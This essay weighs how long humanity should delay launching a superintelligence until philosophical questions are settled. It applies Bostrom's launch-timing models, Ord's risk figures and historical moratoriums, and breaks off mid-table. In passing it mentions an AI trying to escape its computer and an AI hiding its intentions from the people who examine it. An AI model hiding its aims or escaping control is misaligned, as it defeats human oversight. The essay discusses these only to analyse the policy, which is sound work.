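### Comparing the wait with the launch

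Advocates of caution can reply that AI is the largest danger on most of these lists. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is higher than his estimates for all other risks combined, and AI accounts for nearly all of the Metaculus figure.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that a successful launch would end every other existential risk. With Ord's figures for those other risks, a ten-year wait improves our overall chances if it brings the launch risk below about 9.2%. A hundred-year wait has to bring it below about 1.4%. We would have only a 40% chance of surviving a thousand-year wait, so even a perfectly safe launch at the end of it would leave us with worse overall chances than launching today.

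The case for waiting is stronger if a hasty launch is riskier than this. At a 50% launch risk, waiting a century is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 45%. But waiting a thousand years at today's level of background risk is worthwhile only if launching now is more than 60% likely to end in catastrophe. So the danger of AI is a good reason to wait for decades, and perhaps for a century, but it can't justify waiting for millennia unless the other risks fall.

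### Making the wait safer

The risk of other catastrophes could fall during the wait, because we can work on more than philosophy. Ord describes several ways to protect ourselves against pandemics without a superintelligence. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage and detect an unknown virus before anybody feels ill. Offices and schools could filter their air as thoroughly as airliners do, or kill germs with ultraviolet light that may be safe for skin and eyes. Before Covid, vaccines typically took a decade or more to develop, but scientists produced several against Covid within a year.

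Progress like this makes a long wait much safer. If Ord's 0.09% a year stayed constant, a thousand years would carry a 60% risk. If the annual risk halved every fifty years, the total risk would be about 6% even if we waited forever, which is less than the risk of a single century at today's rate.

Humanity has reduced some catastrophic risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s, and that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometer across. But Ord expects nuclear arsenals to grow again, and he was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent after Covid on preparing for future pandemics.

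Waiting a few decades would add only a few percentage points of risk, even at today's rate. A wait of several millennia would be safe only if people kept the yearly risk falling through hundreds of changes of government, while inventing things that nobody has thought of yet. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, because our immune systems might not recognize them. A society that waited a thousand years would face many more warnings like this and would have to heed nearly all of them. Ord's idea of a long reflection avoids part of the problem, because the reflection starts only once the main existential risks are under control.

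### The AI we already have

Delaying superintelligence doesn't remove the AI that people already use. Ord expects language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism, because they help people with little training follow the latest techniques. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that someone will rises with the number of people who can. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey cited by Longterm Wiki, experts thought AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

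Bostrom thinks AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates than lower them at first, by spreading bioweapons and swarms of armed drones or by provoking a major war. He sees this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. These dangers make each year of waiting riskier, although advocates of caution can fairly blame them on building AI quickly, not on waiting.

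Most epidemics fall far short of causing extinction, so we can't simply apply the survey's fivefold increase to Ord's figures. But if the existential risk from engineered pandemics did rise by that much, the background risk would be about 2% over a decade and 20% over a century. Waiting a decade might still be worthwhile, but waiting a century would be riskier than launching immediately at a 10% risk. Anyone who wants to wait that long therefore has to control existing AI, or stop building more capable systems well before superintelligence, as Dickens recommends.

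## How long is it worth waiting if philosophy moves slowly?

To apply a marginal rule, we have to choose rates for how quickly waiting makes a launch safer and how quickly waiting does harm. We can then replace "wait until philosophy is solved" with a date. People who disagree about how fast philosophy moves, or about whom to count, will choose different rates and get very different dates.

### The best date for people now alive

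Bostrom calculates the best launch date for people now alive from four quantities:

- m0, the yearly death rate before a launch. He uses 1/40, or 2.5%, because the average person has about 40 years left.
- m1, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400.
- p0, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r, the rate at which research lowers that risk. After t years of waiting, the risk is p0·e^(−rt). If it falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

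If we launch after t years, the number of years an average person can expect to live is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) × 1/m1.

The first part is the time people live through while they wait. In the second part, e^(−m0·t) is the chance of surviving the wait, the bracket is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/m1 is the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose that the launch risk has fallen to p. Another year of waiting lowers it by about r·p. But a fraction m0 of people will die during that year, and 1 − p of them would have survived a launch. We subtract m1 from this loss because the others at least get to live through the year. The best moment to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal:

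r·p = m0·(1 − p) − m1.

Solving for p gives the risk at which waiting should stop:

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The best date is the moment when the launch risk falls to this level:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If t* is negative, the risk is already below the stopping level and the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. It reaches the stopping risk, about 19%, after 9.4 years. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by about five percentage points. The loss from deaths that year is only about 1.25 points, because half of the people who die would have died in the launch anyway. By the ninth year, the gain and the loss are both about two points.

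| How much the risk falls each year | Stopping risk | Best wait if the risk is 20% today | 50% today | 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If philosophy moves very fast, the wait is short because the work is soon done, but it is also worth waiting only a short time, or not at all, if philosophy moves very slowly. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% of its current value each year, waiting a year gains half a percentage point and loses 1.25 points. Waiting another year is no better, because the gain shrinks as the risk does. A heart patient would be in the same position if the only surgeon were improving so slowly that the disease would probably kill the patient before the surgeon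 got much better.

With a starting risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile in this model only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year. Even at the most favorable speed, the best wait is just under ten years.

### If the danger is a philosophical mistake

Bostrom doesn't apply his formula to philosophical mistakes, so the numbers below are illustrations, not his results. To use it this way, we have to consider a mistake that would be as bad as death for people now alive.

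Suppose a superintelligence does exactly what people ask, and everyone asks it to make them immortal by replacing their brain with a digital emulation. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54% of philosophers thought this would kill a person. If they are right, humanity would go extinct and leave billions of digital copies behind. Say we put the chance of a mistake like this at 50%.

If philosophers could reduce the chance of a disastrous mistake by 10% a year, it would be worth waiting 9.4 years, but at 1% a year it wouldn't be worth waiting at all. The lower figure seems closer to philosophy's record. Dai thought it fairly likely that we would need at least a hundred years. Even if a century of steady work reduced the chance from 50% to 5%, that would be a reduction of only about 2.3% a year, which is slightly too slow to justify any delay. So anyone who agrees with Dai about the speed of philosophy,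 and counts only people now alive, has an argument for launching AI without waiting for it.

I don't put much trust in this verdict, because small changes to the model reverse it. The model uses a death rate of 2.5%, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. At the actual rate, a year of waiting loses about 0.4 percentage points at first, so a gain of half a point justifies it. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be perhaps ten years instead of none.

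The answer also depends on how people value their own future. The table below gives Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50%, adding one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Best wait if the risk falls 10% a year | 1% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | None | None |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 142.3 years |
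| Life after the launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | None | None |
| People also dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |

In the second row, slower progress leads to a longer wait. At that discount rate, a launch with a 50% risk is worse than no launch, so people should wait until the risk is lower, however long that takes. But a 142-year wait would outlast everyone now alive, so for them it amounts to giving up on superintelligence.

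Many philosophical mistakes wouldn't harm people alive today. For example, if we filled the galaxy with programs that suffer, we might live comfortably on their work. On a person-affecting view that ignores beings who don't exist yet, the risk from such a mistake is close to zero, so avoiding it is no reason to wait.

### Counting future people

On an impersonal view, the aim is to make it as likely as possible that humanity gets a good long-term future. Let h be the fraction of the expected value of that future that we lose in each year of waiting. After t years, the value we can expect is

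e^(−ht) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)),

where 1 stands for certain success. An extra year now gains r·p and loses h·(1 − p), so we should stop waiting when the launch risk reaches

p = h/(h + r).

Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI imply an h of about 0.1% a year. If the risk of a disastrous philosophical mistake is 20% today and falls by 1% a year, the stopping risk is about 9%, and we reach it after about 79 years. Waiting that long raises the overall chance of success from 80% to 84%. Waiting much longer would shrink this gain, and after 200 years the risk of other catastrophes would have erased it, leaving us slightly worse off than if we had launched immediately.

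On this view too, progress can be too slow to justify waiting. With the same background risk and 20% chance of a mistake, a delay is worthwhile only if that chance falls by more than 0.4% a year.

Suppose that humanity has eliminated every other danger and loses only a billionth of the future each year, as in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. Even if the risk of a mistake falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 12,000 years, which is longer than writing has existed but still finite. By then the risk is one in a million.

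The best date therefore depends heavily on the background risk, and the safer people make the wait, the longer it is worth waiting. If the background risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, and the risk of a mistake fell by 1% a year as before, the best wait would be about 230 years instead of 79. If the background risk halved every fifty years, it would fall faster than the risk of a mistake. Another year of waiting would then always gain more than it lost, so even a marginal rule would never end the wait. But launching after three centuries, when the risk of a mistake would be down to 1%, would lower the chance of success by less than one percentage point compared with waiting longer.

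Damon Binder published a simple model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarizes it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Binder was thinking about AI that disobeys its makers, where research might be quicker. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1%, the launch risk when waiting should end is only about 1%.

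Binder also noticed that making launches safer could lead a government to launch too soon. A government that fears a nuclear attack may worry more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, the same formula gives it a stopping risk of about 9%. If philosophers then reduced the risk of a disastrous mistake from 12% to 8%, this government might launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%.

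### When progress stops

When philosophy makes no progress, a threshold rule prolongs the wait, while a marginal rule ends it. Suppose philosophers reduce the risk of a disastrous mistake from 50% to 30% in twenty years and then get completely stuck. Someone who insists on 1% will wait forever, or until a pandemic or a war kills everyone. Someone who follows a marginal rule will launch at 30%, because waiting another year gains nothing.

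A 30% risk is horrifying, and many people would refuse to take it. But if the risk can't fall any further and the yearly chance of some other catastrophe stays above some fixed level greater than zero, refusing only means that something else destroys humanity later. On an impersonal view that treats every failure as no worse than extinction, even a 90% risk would be better than certain destruction later.

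Under the marginal rule, the wait can also end while philosophy is still making progress, if other work progresses faster. Suppose a launch today has a 30% chance of failing for technical reasons and a separate 20% chance of failing because of a philosophical mistake. Engineers reduce the technical risk by 10% a year, while philosophers reduce theirs by 0.1%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years. By then the technical risk is below 1%, but the philosophical risk has only fallen from 20% to about 19%.

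Bostrom's more elaborate model allows for uneven progress. He expects safety research to speed up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after that point, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. The best pause ends at one of these slowdowns, after 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50% and after 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

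He also finds that it can be worth hurrying to reach this productive period. In a scenario where the system would otherwise take twenty years to build and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to build it right away if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". I doubt the advice carries over to philosophy. Engineers can study a finished system to find out whether it obeys instructions, but they can't learn from its obedience whether an emulated person is still the same person.

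Applying the marginal rule only one year ahead would be a mistake. Suppose that current philosophers can't get the risk below 20%, but parents have begun to have children with enhanced intelligence, as Dai hoped, and these children will reduce the risk to 2% when they grow up in thirty years. The first year of waiting gains nothing, so the rule would favor launching immediately, with an 80% chance of success. Waiting thirty years gives about a 95% chance, even with a background risk of 0.1% a year. A better rule is to wait as long as launching at some later date has a better chance of success than launching today, allowing for everything that might go wrong before then.

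Bostrom's approach doesn't delay the launch forever, as long as research is making progress. One LessWrong commenter worried that it would, because if we calculate today that we should wait three years, and everyone alive next year also has 40 years left on average, we would seem to get the same answer next year. But if the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and a year later, when the risk is 45%, the best wait is 8.4 years. The launch date doesn't move because the risk level at which it is best to stop waiting stays the same from year to year.

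### When it is best never to launch

All these formulas treat a failed launch as equivalent to death or extinction, but philosophical mistakes could have worse results. If a superintelligence ran trillions of suffering programs for a million years because its builders thought software couldn't feel, that would be worse than if a pandemic had killed everyone before the launch.

Let success be worth 1 and extinction 0, and suppose that a failed launch is nine times as bad as success is good. A launch with a 20% risk is then worth

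0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1,

which is worse than extinction. We should launch only if the risk is below 10%. If philosophers get stuck at 20%, we should never launch at all.

How bad failure would be also affects how long to wait when progress is slow. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 20% and falls by 0.1% of its current value each year, while other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If failure means extinction, it is best to launch immediately. If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, it is best to wait about 1,400 years, until the risk is 5%. Another catastrophe would have about a 75% chance of ending humanity before then, but on these numbers waiting is still better than launching sooner.

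Someone with this view can accept that the wait may never end and reject premise 4 of the indefinite-delay objection, since never building superintelligence would be better than building it badly. But they need to believe that mistakes of this kind are fairly likely and extremely bad. If such a mistake has only a 1% chance, launching is still better than never launching unless the mistake is more than 99 times as bad as success is good.

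People now alive could also have reason never to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, this happens when research makes no progress and the risk is above 97%, or above 44% if each year counts 3% less than the one before.

### What we might learn by waiting

So far, we have chosen a launch date in advance. But we might learn something while we wait that changes our minds, and economists have a way to value that chance to learn. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterward.

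Imagine a company that could earn $100 million by flooding a valley for a dam. There is a 50% chance that the valley contains a rare plant worth $180 million in medicines, and otherwise it contains nothing of value. If the company builds now, society gains $10 million on average. If it sends botanists to search first and builds only if they find nothing, society gains $50 million on average, minus any losses from the delay. So waiting can be better even when building now looks worthwhile.

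Economists call the extra benefit of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information we gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

If launching a superintelligence would lock in its values, the decision meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to satisfy. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Botanists can search a valley without flooding it, but we won't learn whether an emulated person survives just by waiting. If we could learn this only by building advanced AI, we would learn very little from a pause that stopped us from building it.

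Waiting has irreversible consequences too. People who die during the wait don't come back, and a civilization that dies out in a nuclear war loses every option it was trying to preserve by waiting.

### Testing for philosophical mistakes

In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers can learn about it through testing. The chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so it averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time safety work removes another 20% of the remaining risk. The chance of failing the test equals the system's risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. If we ignore the safety work done between tests, one pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%.

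The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and keep working if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. In the scenario with no initial wait, this policy leads to an average pause of 1.4 years if the true risk started at 1%, and 8.9 years if it started at 99%. Someone who had to choose a fixed pause without tests would choose 3.9 years in both cases. The benefit is modest. Testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and lengthens the average wait by about a year. In another scenario, it shortens the average wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom deliberately assumes rather weak tests and stresses that they are useful only if the people in charge act on the results.

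Philosophical mistakes are much harder to test for than obvious misbehavior. If an AI tries to escape from its computer, anyone can see that something is wrong. But an AI that wrongly believes insects can't suffer would pass every test unless the testers already knew that insects can suffer.

We could test philosophical methods and answers in a few ways, all of them imperfect. We could try a method on old questions that are now settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. We could also give the same question to several groups of philosophers who don't communicate and see whether they reach the same answer, though groups with similar educations might make the same mistake. Or we could publish an answer and wait to see whether critics can refute it.

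The last of these is a very weak test. In the earlier example, where each decade of criticism had a 20% chance of exposing a wrong theory of consciousness, a decade without a refutation should raise your confidence in the theory only from 50% to about 56%.

We can still work out a policy for such a weak test. Suppose we will launch a superintelligence based on the theory unless critics refute it, in which case we start again with a new theory that also has a 50% chance of being right. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of finding a mistake that year, multiplied by the value of being able to start again, is greater than the expected loss from other catastrophes. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, from an impersonal view, it is best to launch once a theory has survived about 130 years of criticism, when we would be about 95% confident in it. Including false starts, the process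 would take about 160 years on average and raise humanity's chance of success from 50% to about 81%.

For people now alive, 130 years is far too long. With Bostrom's death rate, the same calculation favors launching immediately, at 50% confidence.

### What the formulas leave out

The most serious problem is that nobody knows p0 or r for philosophical mistakes. We can count the people who die each year, but we can't measure how much a decade of work on consciousness reduces the chance of a disaster. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers even in his own calculations, which are mostly about engineering.

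Most of the calculations also treat every launch as either a complete success or a complete failure. Many philosophical mistakes would be somewhere in between. If a mistake wasted a tenth of the future's value, a 20% chance of making it would be as bad as a 2% chance of extinction. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and progress of 1% a year, waiting should stop once the chance of complete failure falls to 9%, and 2% is already well below that.

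The formulas also leave out ways of helping people who die during the wait. One of Bostrom's readers called it absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk if a later superintelligence could probably revive people from preserved brains. If that worked, some of those who died waiting could be brought back, and people now alive could reasonably wait much longer. But very few people have arranged to have their brains preserved, and nobody knows whether it works.

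Bostrom admits that no one can choose a launch date alone, since many companies and governments with different goals influence it. He also points out that there may be no single launch, because companies may release a series of systems, each slightly more powerful than the last. A marginal rule would then have to apply to each release, and the most important philosophical questions would be those that affect the next irreversible step.

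Philosophy could also speed up. In the example with the 79-year wait, suppose that better funding or more capable researchers made the risk of a mistake fall by 3% a year instead of 1%. The best wait would drop to about 61 years, and the overall chance of success would rise from 84% to 91%. For people now alive who face a 50% risk, waiting isn't worthwhile at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the best wait would be about four years.

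## Could a temporary wait become permanent?

To calculate the best launch date, we have to assume that somebody will end the wait then. But the people in charge by that time may not want to. If so, the solved-philosophy requirement could lead to a permanent ban even if philosophers finish their work.

### How long a reflection, and what would end it?

Philosophers who favor a long reflection have suggested lengths from a few centuries to a million years. In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that "centuries (or more)" would be worthwhile. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that collects the book's passages on the subject, quotes him as wanting a final answer about which kind of future is best. He hopes to find the true answer, if moral questions have one, or otherwise the answer people would converge on after ideal reflection. If people would still disagree, he would accept the best available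 compromise, which might give different worldviews different galaxies.

In a 2019 research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Hilary Greaves and colleagues mentioned a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which people would work out what is ultimately of value (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). They left open whether humanity needs such a period and how to organize one.

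In one 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years. He compared this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity lasts for a billion years, 10,000 years is like about seven hours of an 80-year life. As MichaelA quotes him, MacAskill hoped that people with different values would converge on a goal they could all support. If they couldn't, part of civilization might pursue art and flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss.

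Dai got the figure of "thousands or millions of years" from MacAskill, but wanted the period to last until people had solved the philosophical problems, which is harder than reaching a compromise. Two groups that disagree about the value of art and bliss can each take half the galaxies without changing their minds. Compromise is much harder if one group thinks the other's half will be full of suffering slaves.

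*Reading List Preview* also asks how anyone could know that the reflection was complete. It raises the concern that participants may decide that anyone who still disagrees hasn't reflected enough. They could then announce that everyone had converged when many people hadn't.

The indefinite-delay objection applies only to versions of the long reflection that make superintelligence wait, and not every version does. Ord said in 2026 that he had meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. But MacAskill's 2018 descriptions include AIs that supply moral arguments and people far more intelligent than we are now.

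### Why nobody might end it

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection could continue forever. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values would come to see it as normal, and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, even a small group that liked things as they were could block it.

A consensus can be very hard to reach even when almost everyone wants to end the wait. Suppose 200 governments must all agree to lift a ban, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. If the rule required only a two-thirds majority, they would be almost certain to lift the ban.

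Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could keep such a project going for 10,000 years, or that there is a single best future for them to discover. Stocker also asks why people who did manage it would ever want to stop. By then, hundreds of generations would have built their careers and institutions around an open question, and philosophers whose jobs depended on it staying open could always find another premise to dispute.

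The static world might also be bad for philosophy. Larks argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022) that engineering teaches people to follow chains of logic and earns them respect for doing so, which helps moral philosophers too. Larks adds that ideas compete, partly by helping the people who hold them survive and have children, and that a society with little war and a capped population would weaken this competition. It isn't clear that this would be a loss, since an idea can spread because its believers have many children and shun unbelievers, whether or not it is true.

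In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett worries about the standard of proof because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He doubts that companies required to prove their systems safe could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries. One commenter replied that a decades-long pause would be worthwhile if it gave us even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure. A regulator could eventually approve a launch if the standard were 80% confidence, but might never do so if it were proof. Requiring proof of philosophical answers would create the same problem, since a theory of consciousness that survives centuries of criticism could still be wrong.

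Barnett thinks a long pause would also become more frightening to end. If computers keep improving while nobody is allowed to train advanced AI, companies could suddenly train much more powerful systems once the pause ends. He says the price of computation has halved every two to three years. At that rate, the same budget would buy between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation after twenty years. A government that feared this jump might keep extending the pause, although it could instead raise the permitted amount of computation a little each year.

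Bostrom suggests that a pause might last because people procrastinate. Someone who has decided to go swimming may keep putting off getting into the cold water, because people often care far more about discomfort now than about the same discomfort later. Suppose launching advanced AI causes 10 units of upheaval in the year it happens and brings 15 units of benefit afterward, and a government gives half weight to everything after the current year. The government values launching this year at 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and launching next year at 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, so it plans to launch next year. When next year comes, it does the same calculation and postpones again.

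Bostrom notes that something similar could happen even if nobody procrastinates, because the people who control the decision may always be fairly young and healthy. A committee of fifty-year-olds might prefer to wait twenty years, but by then a new committee of fifty-year-olds would have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. People who are eighty or seriously ill would gain most from an early launch, but they would never be in charge. However, if research kept making a launch safer, each committee would have less reason to wait than the one before.

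Bostrom expects competition to prevent most of this procrastination. If the leading company pauses voluntarily, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a popular movement that stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Unfortunately, such a ban would also best prevent a reckless government from launching first.

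### What happened to earlier bans

Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The table covers five of his examples. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, and gain-of-function research can make viruses more contagious or deadly.

| What people stopped | The original plan | What happened next |
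|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | A voluntary halt while scientists assessed the dangers | Scientists agreed at a conference in February 1975 to resume most of the work under safety rules |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | A pause during a policy review | The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals individually |
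| Nuclear tests, 1958 | A voluntary halt during treaty negotiations | The Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing in 1961, then agreed in 1963 to test only underground |
| Human reproductive cloning, mostly from the late 1990s | Different rules in different countries | Dozens of countries still forbid it |
| Older German nuclear reactors, 2011 | A three-month shutdown for safety checks | Parliament voted that summer to close every reactor in the country, and the last three closed in 2023 |

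The history does not fit neatly into Barnett's two categories. He says the 1963 test ban later codified the 1958 moratorium, but the moratorium collapsed two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb in history in between. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years, and in 2025 the US government again suspended funding for some of this research.

Germany is Barnett's best example of a temporary measure that became permanent, but a 2002 law had already required the country to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, months before the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and reversed that decision afterward. The three-month shutdown gave the anti-nuclear movement a chance to win a decades-old argument.

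In the cases where a ban ended, influential people wanted to resume the work, and safety rules could replace the ban. Biologists were eager to use recombinant DNA, and they could agree on the laboratory precautions each kind of experiment needed. By contrast, few powerful people need to clone a human being, and many people think it is wrong, however safe it becomes. The 1963 treaty has lasted partly because it let countries continue testing nuclear weapons underground. Germany could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity.

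Companies and governments want superintelligence far more than anyone has wanted cloned babies. In that respect it resembles recombinant DNA, and a permanent ban is less likely. But there are no safety rules for superintelligence that most experts trust, and people could come to see it, like cloning, as something decent societies don't do.

A temporary ban on commercial whaling is still in force even though researchers answered the question that was supposed to end it. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider the decision by 1990. By 1994, it had accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches. But lifting the ban requires a three-quarters majority, and many member countries now object to killing whales at all. Norway and Iceland have hunted whales despite the ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the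 same.

This case supports Hanson's worry about voting rules, but it also suggests that a global ban can last for decades without stopping everybody. None of these bans has lasted even a century, so they provide little evidence about a reflection lasting thousands of years.

### Would a long pause need a police state?

Barnett argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with extremely intrusive powers. Countries can't agree to get rid of tax havens, although most governments would benefit. A country that broke a ban on advanced AI might gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett thinks it could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

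Enforcement would also get harder every year. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to train some image-recognition systems halved about every nine months because researchers found better algorithms. Suppose a forbidden AI costs $1 billion to train today. If algorithms kept improving at that rate and computer prices halved every two and a half years, anyone with $10,000 could train it after about ten years. If the ban stopped all progress in algorithms but not in computers, this would take about forty years.

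Both kinds of progress would probably slow under a ban, since companies would have less reason to pay for them. But to stop progress in algorithms completely, governments would have to prevent researchers from sharing ideas, which most free countries protect as speech. Barnett quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones record constantly, and "freedom officers" watch the recordings for suspicious activity.

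Barnett doubts that the damage would end with the pause. He points out that people in the former East Germany are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. After a century of surveillance, people might remain distrustful and obedient even once there was no reason to ban AI.

A commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly end the pause rather than accept totalitarianism, so calling for a pause raises the risk of totalitarianism only slightly. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That shows totalitarian government is a real danger, but not that a pause would cause it. Most of those autocracies began for reasons unrelated to restricting a technology, and none controls the whole world.

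If Barnett is right about the falling cost of AI, an ordinary pause is more likely to break down than to last forever. The first people to build superintelligence might then be the ones most willing to break the law. A permanent ban would need a much stronger regime, and advocates of a long wait have to explain how they could enforce the wait for centuries without creating such a regime.

### Would everything have to stop?

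Hanson assumes that a long reflection would have to prevent nearly all major change. Over a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, so he thinks a society that wanted to keep its options open would need to control these choices too.

In the 2026 discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that Hanson was attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill had ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading humanity throughout the galaxy, would have to wait. People could still cure diseases, change their governments and invent better batteries.

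This largely answers the worry that people would get used to a world without change, but not the worry about consensus, because somebody would still have to decide which technologies were radical and when to allow them. Ordinary change could also alter people's values before the reflection was over, as Hanson fears. Ord is less worried by this because he sees the reflection as continuing the messy process through which philosophy, politics and religion have improved morality over the last three thousand years. He doesn't want a formal structure for it, partly because such a structure could get stuck.

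Ord's conditions for ending the wait are also fairly flexible. Humanity would delay a dangerous technology until it was sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or until it had worked out a safer version. The condition about unavoidable risk matters most for the objection that the delay could be indefinite. If philosophers got stuck and people became convinced that the remaining risk would never fall, Ord's rule would let them launch anyway if they judged it worthwhile. In this respect, it is closer to a marginal rule than to a threshold rule.

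Ord wants humanity to bring existential risk under control before it settles down to reflect. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* summarizes an objection to this order. To eliminate nearly all existential risk, people would probably have to make large, irreversible decisions about world government, human enhancement and settling space, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to help with.

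In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that humans can't safely build or oversee powerful AI because we are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, overconfident about both, easily manipulated, and strongly motivated by status. More time to think wouldn't necessarily fix these flaws. Dai therefore expects humanity to become secure only after correcting most of them, and fears that people might stop too early because they wrongly believe they are ready.

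Dai says that the process "may or may not end up succeeding". The main reason for hope is that people have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time. If that progress stopped, Dai's position would give us no reason to launch, since the same flawed humans would be in charge. So the objection applies more strongly to Dai than to Ord. Dai can still deny premise 4, the claim that never building superintelligence would be too great a loss, by arguing that flawed humans would probably build something worse than no superintelligence at all.

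One commenter thought much of Dai's list would disappear if people stopped treating morality as a research problem with a correct solution. They suggested replacing the general complaint about moral theory with a list of the specific questions we must answer before doing anything irreversible. That would make it easier to tell when the wait should end, though people could always add another question.

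*For A Deep Reflection* (2026) makes a much more modest proposal, that people think carefully, with the help of advanced AI, before they transform the universe. It accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, but suggests that reflection with AI might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. One commenter objected that today's AIs aren't good at genuinely creative thinking, so the reflection would still happen at human speed. The commenter also warned that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience. An argument with twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of being right throughout.

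A wait of a few years is unlikely to become permanent. But the essay proposes that people reflect before settling the galaxy, not before building superintelligence, and predicts that a superintelligence will help. It therefore drops the requirement to solve philosophy before building advanced AI.

### How likely is forever?

Barnett doesn't find a permanent ban particularly plausible. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Such restrictions could still end after thirty or two hundred years.

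A ban is also easier to reverse than a launch. If we keep a ban for too long, our grandchildren can lift it, but they may not be able to undo a superintelligence that has locked in the wrong values. This is a strong reason to treat the two mistakes differently, but it assumes that our grandchildren will be alive and free to lift the ban.

We can estimate how much an open-ended ban would cost on an impersonal view. Let q be the chance each year that people lift the ban, and h the chance each year that some other catastrophe ends humanity's potential. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is

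h/(h + q).

Ord's figures for risks other than AI imply an h of about 0.09%.

| Chance of lifting the ban each year | Average length if nothing else intervenes | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
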